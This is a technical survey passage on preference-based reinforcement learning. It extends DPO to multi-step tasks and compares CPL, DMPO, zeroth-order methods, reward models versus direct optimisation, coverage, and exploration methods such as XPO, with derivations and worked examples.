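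Reinforcement learning researchers describe these tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and the policy picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. The step earns a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The transitions are deterministic if every action in every state has only one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise. Many methods multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. In preference learning the reward stands for what the annotator cares about, and the learner never observes it.

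This section mainly uses three quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected total future reward from state $s$ under the best policy, including any penalty for departing from the reference policy. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total when the policy takes action $a$ first. The difference, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the advantage, which measures how good a choice $a$ is in that state.

### A normalising constant for every state

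At any single state, the algebra behind DPO still works, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward because an action now matters for its consequences too:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s).$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. In ordinary DPO, both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $V^*(s)$ and it cancels. Two trajectories through a longer task visit different states, each with its own $V^*(s)$.

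A two-step task shows the problem. Let β be 1 and let the reference policy choose between two actions at random. The first action earns nothing and leads to state L or state R. In L both actions earn 1, while in R one earns 2 and the other 0. The value is then 1 in L and 1.43 in R. Suppose one trajectory goes to R and earns 2, and another goes to L and earns 1. Their rewards differ by 1, but the log-ratios of their final actions are 0.57 and 0, which differ by only 0.57. The missing 0.43 is the difference between the values of R and L.

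The rest of the gap comes from the first action. R is worth 0.43 more than L, so the optimal policy favours going to R, and the log-ratios of the first actions differ by 0.43. Adding the log-ratios over both steps gives the correct gap of 1.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, proved that this works for text in general. They treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition is deterministic, since it just appends the token. Each token's log-ratio, times β, then equals $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$. In the sum over an answer, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and a finished answer has no future value, which leaves

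$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}=\sum_t r_t-V^*(s_0).$$

Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels even if their lengths differ greatly. The result is the usual DPO loss, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Each token's log-ratio in DPO can therefore be read as an estimate of how much that token helped or hurt the answer. The trained policy provides a score for every token, even though the annotator judged only the complete answer. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that any per-token reward has an equivalent log-ratio form with the same optimal policy, so using only log-ratios does not, in principle, exclude any optimal policy. With limited data, though, comparisons of whole answers mostly constrain each answer's total score, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens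 fit the labels equally well.

### What is left over outside text

The cancellation needs deterministic transitions, a shared starting state, and trajectories that run to the end of the task. Robotics data often has none of these. The annotators of Christiano and colleagues watched clips of a second or two, which could begin in different states and stop halfway through a movement. With γ = 1, the total reward in a clip of $T$ steps is

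$$\sum_t r_t=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_T)+\text{luck}.$$

The luck term sums, over the steps, the difference between the outcome, $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the action's expected value, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. A DPO-style loss fits only the log-ratios, so if annotators judge clips by total reward, it wrongly attributes everything else on the right-hand side to the actions.

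Episode length causes a separate problem for both reward models and direct methods. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If it instead gained a point per step, the best policy would be to avoid the goal for ever. But comparisons between clips of equal length would be the same in both tasks, because adding the same amount to every step raises both clips' totals equally. Many experimenters make all episodes the same length, which hides the problem.

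### Judging decisions instead of rewards

So far the annotator has compared the total reward in each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They doubt that people do this. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car is driving fast towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, a car narrowly avoids a serious crash and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains a collision, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

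Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which its decisions fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of the difference in their regret, just as Bradley–Terry uses the difference in scores. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind are always enough to identify the optimal policies, and showed that labels based on partial return can fail to do so, for example when episodes vary in length or when the labels contain no noise.

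Regret suits direct methods well, because the advantage is exactly what a policy's log-probabilities encode. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, built a method on this. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) starts from an objective that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

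The temperature α sets how much variety is worth. At each state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$. This is the problem from the derivation of DPO without a reference policy, and it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\log Z(s).$$

Moving the constant into the exponent turns the policy into $\pi^*(a|s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}$, and therefore

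$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s).$$

The optimal advantage is a scaled log-probability. Call the preferred segment $\tau^+$ and the other $\tau^-$. The regret model with discounting makes the probability of the observed label depend on the two discounted sums of advantages, so one can replace each advantage with $\alpha\log\pi^*$, put the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and fit the labels by maximum likelihood:

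$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)\right].$$

This is supervised learning on pairs of segments, with no reward model, value function or sampling during training. For example, a policy might make each action in the preferred segment 1.1 times as likely as the corresponding action in the other segment. With segments of 64 steps, α = 0.1 and no discounting, the total log-probabilities then differ by 6.1, and the predicted probability that the first segment is preferred is 65%.

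The state-dependent constant does not have to cancel here, because the annotator is assumed to have already subtracted $V^*(s)$ by judging each action against what was possible in that state. The two segments can therefore start in different states and stop before the task is finished, and lucky or unlucky outcomes do not distort the comparison.

Hejna and colleagues also derive a version with a reference policy, which replaces $\log\pi_\theta$ with the log-ratio. For one-step segments that start from the same state, this version is DPO. Without discounting, it has the same form as the token-level DPO loss, which is derived from a different assumption about the labels. If the labels are based on total reward, the formula is valid for complete trajectories that start from the same state and have deterministic transitions, whereas if they reflect regret, it is valid in any Markov decision process.

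### What the CPL guarantees cover

Hejna and colleagues proved that, given unlimited labels that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy exactly. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, so they cannot all increase together. In a reward model, by contrast, adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

CPL also provably learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however little data it has. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward $\alpha\log\pi$. The result does not establish whether the reward resembles the annotator's.

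When the dataset is small, CPL, like offline DPO, can fail to penalise a policy for choosing actions absent from the data. Suppose a state has three actions and the dataset compares only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% then has the same CPL loss as one with 10%, 10% and 80%. To break the tie, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first policy's loss becomes 0.88 and the second's 1.43, so training favours the policy that chooses only actions in the data.

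The assumption about annotators is also demanding. They must recognise good decisions, which is harder the less they know about the task, and share the discount factor used in the loss. Strictly, they must also measure regret against the slightly randomised optimum of the CPL objective instead of the best policy, although the difference shrinks as α does. Hejna and colleagues generated the labels in their main simulated robot experiments from a trained expert policy's estimates of regret. Those experiments therefore test how well CPL learns when its assumption holds, but not whether people behave that way.

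### Which assumption fits human choices

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van loses one or two points per move depending on the road surface, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Online workers learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and then compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

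Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, for the choice a person actually made. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that had improved the van's position more. Reward functions learned under the regret assumption also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set had fewer than about 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, although regret almost always led to the higher return.

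So regret fits better, but neither model fits closely, and the advantage in training shrank as the number of labels grew. A more important limit here is that the game was deterministic, so each move always had the same result. In such a task, regret equals the change in expected return, which is the reward collected plus the value of the final state minus the value of the first. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where a path leads, but it cannot show whether they forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

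Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated the two ideas and tested one version of the game with chance in it. Tunnels sent the van to a random other tunnel, so entering one was worth the risk far from the destination but a mistake close to it. The researchers varied only the question they asked each group. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved answers slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. A question meant to draw attention to how the path turned out unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret. Each group had ten people, and the results are weak evidence of how people treat luck.

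The same study found larger effects in the deterministic game. Showing people each path's regret or partial return, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices follow that quantity more closely. Training people to use regret did not carry over to a second game with different rules, possibly because the calculation had tired them out. The design of the labelling task therefore partly determines how annotators judge, which matters for a method like CPL that depends on one particular way of judging.

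### A risky action

Suppose a policy can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one whose reward is 2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The risky action is worse on average, since its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

Suppose first that annotators see what happened and judge the outcomes, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. They prefer a win of 2 to the safe payoff 88% of the time and almost never prefer a loss of 10. Overall, the risky action wins

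$$0.8\,\sigma(2)+0.2\,\sigma(-10)\approx 0.70$$

of its comparisons. A direct loss over actions fits that single number. It places the risky action 0.87 points above the safe one, because σ(0.87) is 0.70, when the truth is 0.4 points below. A small β makes the error drastic. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the trained policy prefers the risky action by odds of about 6,000 to 1. The correct odds are 55 to 1 in favour of the safe action.

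This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A loss of 10 is five times as large as a win of 2, but it counts as at most one lost comparison. Over many attempts, luck averages to zero when one adds up rewards, but not when one adds up labels.

Fresh samples do not fix this. Online DPO would draw new pairs from the current policy, and annotators would still favour the risky action in 70% of the informative ones. (When both samples contain the same action, the log-ratios cancel and the pair teaches nothing, even if one attempt won and the other lost.)

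A reward model can do better if its input includes the outcome. It can then learn separate scores for the outcomes, about 2, 0 and −10, which reinforcement learning averages over many attempts to reach −0.4. A reward model that scores only the action taken has the same error as the direct loss.

Even with outcomes as input, training the reward model requires a lot of information about the bad outcome. The risky action would be worth taking if the loss were less than 8. Annotators would prefer an outcome of −8 to the safe payoff in about one comparison in 3,000, and an outcome of −10 in about one in 22,000, so a modest dataset is too small to distinguish the two directly. Comparisons with bad outcomes of intermediate size would help. Knox and colleagues give a sharper version, in which a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability and annotators never make mistakes. Prizes of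 9 and 11 then produce identical labels, although the gamble is worth taking only with the prize of 11.

If the annotators instead judge the decision itself, they prefer the safe action with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%, whichever way the gamble turned out, because its expected value is higher by 0.4. A direct loss recovers this gap exactly. A reward model trained on these labels also leads to the right policy, even if its designers assumed that the labels reflected rewards. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

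The example reflects an old result in decision theory, that a ranking of outcomes does not determine how to choose between gambles over them. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, therefore define preferences over probability distributions of trajectories. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an expected total reward can represent such preferences only under certain conditions, one of which is that mixing the same third possibility into two options never changes which is better. The preferences of someone who finds any chance of a catastrophe unacceptable can violate this condition. An optimal policy can still exist for that person, but no reward function expresses the goal, so neither a reward model nor the regret formula, which is defined from a reward, would represent it correctly.

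### Constraining visits instead of choices

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) keep the assumption that labels follow total reward but change the penalty. They argue that the state-dependent constant cannot cancel over several turns when the penalty applies to the policy's choices. The token-level proof shows that it can cancel in deterministic tasks. Their method, DMPO, also treats length differently.

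It uses the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of the policy's time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The KL penalty applies to this distribution of visits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

Solving this as before gives $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. The entire task now has one constant $Z$, because the probabilities sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

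Each step still contributes one copy of $\beta\log Z$, discounted by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these terms sum to 4.1 copies over 5 steps and 8.8 over 20, so they do not cancel when two trajectories differ in length. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total by the sum of its discount weights, which leaves one copy for each trajectory, so the copies cancel. CPL instead compares segments of equal length.

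The visit frequencies depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which nobody knows. But the loss needs only the ratio of visits under the policy to visits under the reference policy. The same transition probabilities appear in both and drop out, leaving the log-ratios of all the actions taken so far. An early action therefore counts again at every later step. Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of the action at step $t$, counting from 0. Collecting the terms gives a trajectory of $T$ steps the score

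$$S(\tau)=\beta\sum_t\phi(t,T)\,\rho_t,\qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T},$$

and the loss compares the scores of the preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and the other trajectory $\tau^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(S(\tau^+)-S(\tau^-)\big)\right].$$

In a 20-step trajectory with γ = 0.9, the first action has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.61 and the last 0.015. As γ approaches zero, only the first action counts and the loss becomes single-turn DPO on that action.

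Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is, in general, an approximation. The formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ increases visits to each rewarding step separately, but a policy cannot visit a rewarding second step more often without also taking the unrewarding first step that leads there. There may therefore be no policy that produces the visits the formula specifies.

DMPO also does not correct for luck. Its loss scores a trajectory using only the log-ratios of its actions, so a gamble gets the same score whether it wins or loses, and training on outcome-based labels raises the probability of the risky action, as it does in DPO.

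### Comparing the policy with a slightly different one

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give up on any formula that links the optimal policy to the reward. They only ask whether a small change to the current policy is an improvement. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ in the space of the policy's $d$ parameters and make a second policy with parameters $\theta+\mu v$, where μ is small.
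2. Run both policies to get $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ people about each pair, and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the trajectory from the changed policy.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap with the inverse of the preference curve, $\sigma^{-1}(p_n)$, and average the gaps.
5. Move the parameters along $v$ in proportion to the average:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{d}{\mu}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\Big)v,$$

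where η is the learning rate. If the changed policy did worse, the average is negative and the update goes the other way.

Chance causes no bias here because the algorithm converts opinions into rewards before it averages over outcomes. In the gamble, 88% support for a win becomes +2, and almost no support for a loss becomes −10. Averaging these with their probabilities gives −0.4. A direct loss in effect averages the votes first and then converts the result, which gives +0.87. The conversion also requires several people to judge the same pair, because the share of support can't be estimated from one vote. When the vote is unanimous, the algorithm trims the share slightly, since otherwise the difference in reward would be infinite.

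The method does not require Bradley–Terry, only a known, increasing curve that relates reward gaps to choices. Nor does a trajectory's reward have to be a sum over its steps. The cost is in the number of labels. For episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ updates, Zhang and Ying bound the average squared size of the remaining gradient by a constant times

$$Hd\left(\frac1T+\sqrt{\frac dN}\right)+d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}.$$

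Ignoring constants and logarithms, a policy with only 100 parameters needs about 100 million opinions per pair to bring the last term down to 1. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough in practice, but neural network policies have thousands to billions of parameters. A variant that changes only a few parameters at a time takes less computation and has the same bound. The method is also only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy.

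### Chance and online sampling across the methods

| Method | What the labels must reflect | Deterministic transitions needed? | Can it run online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole trajectories | Total reward from a shared start to the end | Yes | Yes, with fresh pairs from the same start |
| CPL | Regret | No | In principle; its authors used only fixed data |
| DMPO | Total reward, adjusted for length | Yes, to avoid bias from luck | In principle; its authors used pairs collected before training |
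| Zeroth-order policy gradient | Total reward, through a known preference curve | No | Always, since each update needs new trajectories |

Zhang and Ying also note that online DPO draws its samples from the neighbourhood of the current policy, but its loss still depends on an optimal-policy formula that fails when transitions are stochastic.

Running online also means that someone has to reset the scene if two new attempts at a physical task are to share a starting state, as two answers to one prompt automatically do. CPL does not require a shared starting state. Its λ correction would presumably matter less online, because a policy that had drifted towards unseen actions would start to produce them, and annotators could then mark them down.

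## Theory: when a reward model or fresh samples should help

In the derivation of DPO, learning with and without a reward model leads to the same policy, but this assumes unlimited preference data and models that can represent any reward or policy. Without those assumptions, the two approaches can produce different policies. Theorists have worked out what a reward model and fresh samples each add, nearly always assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

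### Dimension and sample size

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the routes in a simplified setting with $n$ preference pairs collected in advance. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy's log-probabilities are, before normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. Both forms can represent the truth, and training finds the exact optimum. The error is the amount of true reward the trained policy loses relative to the best policy. Ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the pairs cover the features, it is

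$$\text{reward-model route: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

plus, for both, a cost of order β for staying near the reference policy.

The reward-model route can remove that part of the error by shrinking β, but in DPO this would increase another part of the error, which has β in its denominator. The best compromise for DPO is a β of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which brings its error to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The errors of the two routes then differ only in dimension, so if a task needs 100 reward features but 10,000 policy features, DPO needs about 100 times as many pairs for the same error.

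At a fixed β, the formulas also suggest a crossover, but it seems to come from the way the bounds were derived. With equal dimensions $d$, DPO's error becomes smaller than the reward-model route's when $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, or 100 pairs per feature at β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues conclude that reward models suit small datasets and DPO suits large ones. This is doubtful when the two sets of features are the same, because both routes then fit the same logistic regression and, leaving aside caps on the size of the parameters, return the same policy at the same β. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, likewise note that neither route needs more data than the other in linear problems of this kind. A safer prediction, based on dimension, is that a reward model should help when the reward is much simpler than the policy.

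Nika and colleagues also let the true reward fall outside the linear class, so that even the best linear fit is wrong by up to $\epsilon$. Learning a reward model then adds an error of up to $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is at most the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best policy in its class and the ideal one. A large dataset permits a small β, so this error can vanish, but only if the divergence stays bounded. As β falls, both policies concentrate on their most probable responses. If those responses differ, the divergence can grow like 1/β and cancel the benefit of a smaller β.

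### What each model can represent

Shi and colleagues drop the linear assumption and assume that both routes have unlimited pairs and perfect optimisation, so any remaining difference comes from what the reward model and the policy can represent. They measure performance by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; the reward-model route may not |
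| **Policy cannot** | The reward-model route finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online | Either can win; if the two models have matching limits, the reward-model route ties with offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, reward-model-based training learns the true reward and then picks the best available policy. DPO picks the policy whose log-ratios best reproduce the annotators' choices, and this may be a different policy if none available reproduces them exactly. Freshly sampled pairs change how much each choice counts, but DPO still fits the policy to choices instead of optimising it for reward.

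When the policy and the reward model both have limited capacity, fresh pairs can help because online DPO uses the policy's capacity on the responses it currently produces. The reward model in this comparison is fitted only once, to the reference policy's responses. Refitting it on fresh pairs would presumably help similarly.

In practice, this favours a reward model when the policy is small or partly frozen, and a direct method when the policy is large and the reward model weak. Shi and colleagues tested both cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing reward model as the annotator. The reward-model method did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. Because they created each condition deliberately, these tests provide little evidence about which one holds in a large modern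 model.

### Is judging simpler than generating?

A reward model trained on a set of preference pairs cannot contain more information about the annotators than the pairs do, and labelling new responses with it adds none. Yet this procedure usually beats offline DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

They first prove that the two routes can return the same policy on any dataset, however small or narrow. This holds if the reward model can express exactly the scores that some policy's summed log-probabilities could express, optimisation is exact, and a bonus for varied responses replaces the reference policy. The result extends to DPO with a reference policy if the policy class contains the solutions.

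They explain the gap in practice by arguing that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy, and so easier to learn from few pairs. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the goal without passing through a wall, whereas a policy has to give the correct turn in every cell. Fitting a simple reward model and then optimising against it limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all policies.

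Swamy and colleagues prove that optimising a simple reward model gives the same result as fitting the pairs directly within that smaller set of policies, provided the reinforcement learning step loses nothing and the resulting policy's implied reward is itself simple. They do not prove that ordinary training finds simple reward models, or that it needs fewer pairs to do so. In standard learning theory, the amount of data needed depends on the number of candidates in a class, so two classes of equal size need the same amount. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on the observation that neural networks tend to settle on simple functions.

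Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model has an advantage over DPO in one special case, where a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. With $n$ samples, a reward model can reach a squared error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO can do no better than about $d/n$. DPO does worse because its log-ratio for the first token has to include the value of whatever may follow, as well as the reward. That value depends on the reference policy and can involve all $d$ features, so DPO can't exploit the fact that the reward depends on only $k$.

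The size of this advantage is less certain. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features mattered. With 10,000 features and 5% of them relevant, the two formulas differ by a factor of only about two. The better rate also requires a search over sets of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. A practical estimator has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when $n$ is above roughly $d^2$, and at that size the practical guarantee is weaker than DPO's own. The theorem shows that DPO can lose the reward's sparsity, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward-model training benefits from that sparsity.

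Swamy and colleagues found some support for the argument in experiments that trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Forcing the reward to be a sum of token log-probabilities, with the same network and data, made it less accurate on held-out pairs.

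Further experiments used tasks where the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, a round of online DPO with a reward model added at most about one percentage point to the win rate of an offline DPO policy. It added nothing when the labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Scoring with ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out, so judging is no simpler than generating.

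Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement of any kind. The ROUGE-L test did leave some room, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly. But its reward model had to memorise thousands of summaries and may have been inaccurate, in which case it would not have helped, regardless of why reward models usually do.

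The information argument also applies only when a model trained on the old pairs labels the new ones. If a person or a separate language model judges each new pair, as in the online DPO of Guo and colleagues, every label is new evidence. Fresh samples can then help even if judging is no simpler than generating.

### Coverage

A dataset covers a policy if the responses that the policy would write appear in it often enough. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider pairs written by the reference policy and measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The global coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest value of this ratio over all responses and all policies. If the reference policy writes some response once in a million attempts, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least a million. The local coefficient $C_\kappa$ is restricted to policies whose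 KL divergence from the reference policy is at most κ.

Suppose that both routes fit the true reward with mean squared error $e$ on the reference policy's own responses. Up to constants, the loss in the KL-penalised objective is then at most

$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e},\qquad\qquad \text{reward-model route: } C_{\kappa}\sqrt{e}\ \text{ with }\ \kappa=\frac{2R}{\beta},$$

where the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The value of κ follows from a short argument. Staying at the reference policy costs no penalty, and no policy can beat its average score by more than $2R$. The trained policy would not be optimal if its penalty, β times the KL divergence, exceeded that gain.

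DPO has no such limit, because its implicit rewards are unbounded logarithms and its loss includes only responses in the data. Suppose the reference policy never writes certain responses, and the implicit reward of every response it does write is too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each of those responses has about 9.5% less probability than it should, and the missing probability goes to responses outside the data. The policy still predicts every comparison correctly, because the error is the same for both responses and cancels. Song and colleagues prove that in such cases a policy can fit the data well and still have an infinite KL penalty. Xu and colleagues' counterexample relied on a larger error in the fit.

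A real language model gives every string some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but it is far too large for the guarantee to be of much use. The local guarantee can also be loose. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy allows a response to become up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as before training. The theory is useful for predicting that a narrow dataset should hurt offline DPO more than a method that measures the KL divergence on fresh samples, but not for predicting how much more.

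Those samples do not need labels. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, combines the DPO loss on old pairs with a KL penalty computed on the policy's new, unlabelled responses, without a reward model. In forum-post summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than the one earlier work reported for PPO with the same set-up.

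Moving probability to unseen responses can help. Song and colleagues describe three responses evenly spaced along a feature, each with a third of the reference policy's probability. The data compare only the first two, and the second is preferred. A policy that can only shift probability along the feature might move to 9%, 24% and 67%, making both compared responses less likely. This shift is an improvement if quality keeps rising along the feature, but offline training can't test whether it does.

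Online DPO with fresh labels would supply that check, but Song and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

### Exploration

Sampling from the current policy does not help if a good response is so rare that the policy never writes it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a choice between just two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy that can keep online DPO well short of the optimum for

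$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as β falls. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The reference policy in the proof rarely picks the better response, and online DPO learns nothing about it until it does.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the online DPO loss. Each round draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. After an annotator has labelled the pair, XPO refits the policy to all pairs so far by solving

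$$\min_\pi\ \left\{\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}|x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}|x_i)}\Big)\right\}.$$

The second sum is the DPO loss. The first lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical responses, and α sets its strength. For the optimal policy, β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus the best value attainable for that prompt. Lowering the log-ratio of a familiar response therefore amounts to assuming that a better response exists. The labels fix only the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, so the policy can lower both and try something new. This shift is a risk in offline DPO, but here the annotator soon judges the new response, so a wrong guess becomes useful data.

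To come within ε of the optimum, XPO needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{4R_{\max}},$$

leaving out smaller factors. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $R_{\max}$ the range of the reward. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage by the best dataset that anyone could have collected, instead of the reference policy's own. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however small β is.

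The guarantee requires deterministic transitions, a policy class that contains the optimum, and an exact solution in every round. The last condition is hard to meet because the extra term makes the problem non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder to solve as β falls, which is also when online DPO most needs the extra term.

Count-based exploration, an older approach in reinforcement learning, gives the policy a bonus for actions it has rarely taken. The bonus typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tries. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so the count needs a substitute, such as an estimate of how familiar a response is. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies this approach to preference training.

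### When rewards differ widely

The factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about 55 when rewards span 1 point and about $2\times10^{17}$ when they span 10. Earlier guarantees also grew exponentially with the reward range, and Xie and colleagues considered this growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that it can be avoided in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*.

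Comparisons with a weak opponent make it hard to rank two good responses. Suppose two responses score 8 and 10 points above a third. They beat it 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so it takes thousands of comparisons with the third response to tell them apart. Compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. XPO always draws one response from the reference policy, which becomes a weak opponent as the trained policy improves. Questions with one correct answer are an obvious example, because annotators nearly always prefer the correct answer to a wrong one.

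Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes the exploration bonus to favour policies that might win more comparisons, instead of policies that might earn more reward. It also keeps the opponent fixed for a block of rounds, then replaces it with the policy learned in that block. Each block gains at least a constant amount of reward over a weak opponent, so about $R_{\max}$ blocks are enough to produce a strong one.

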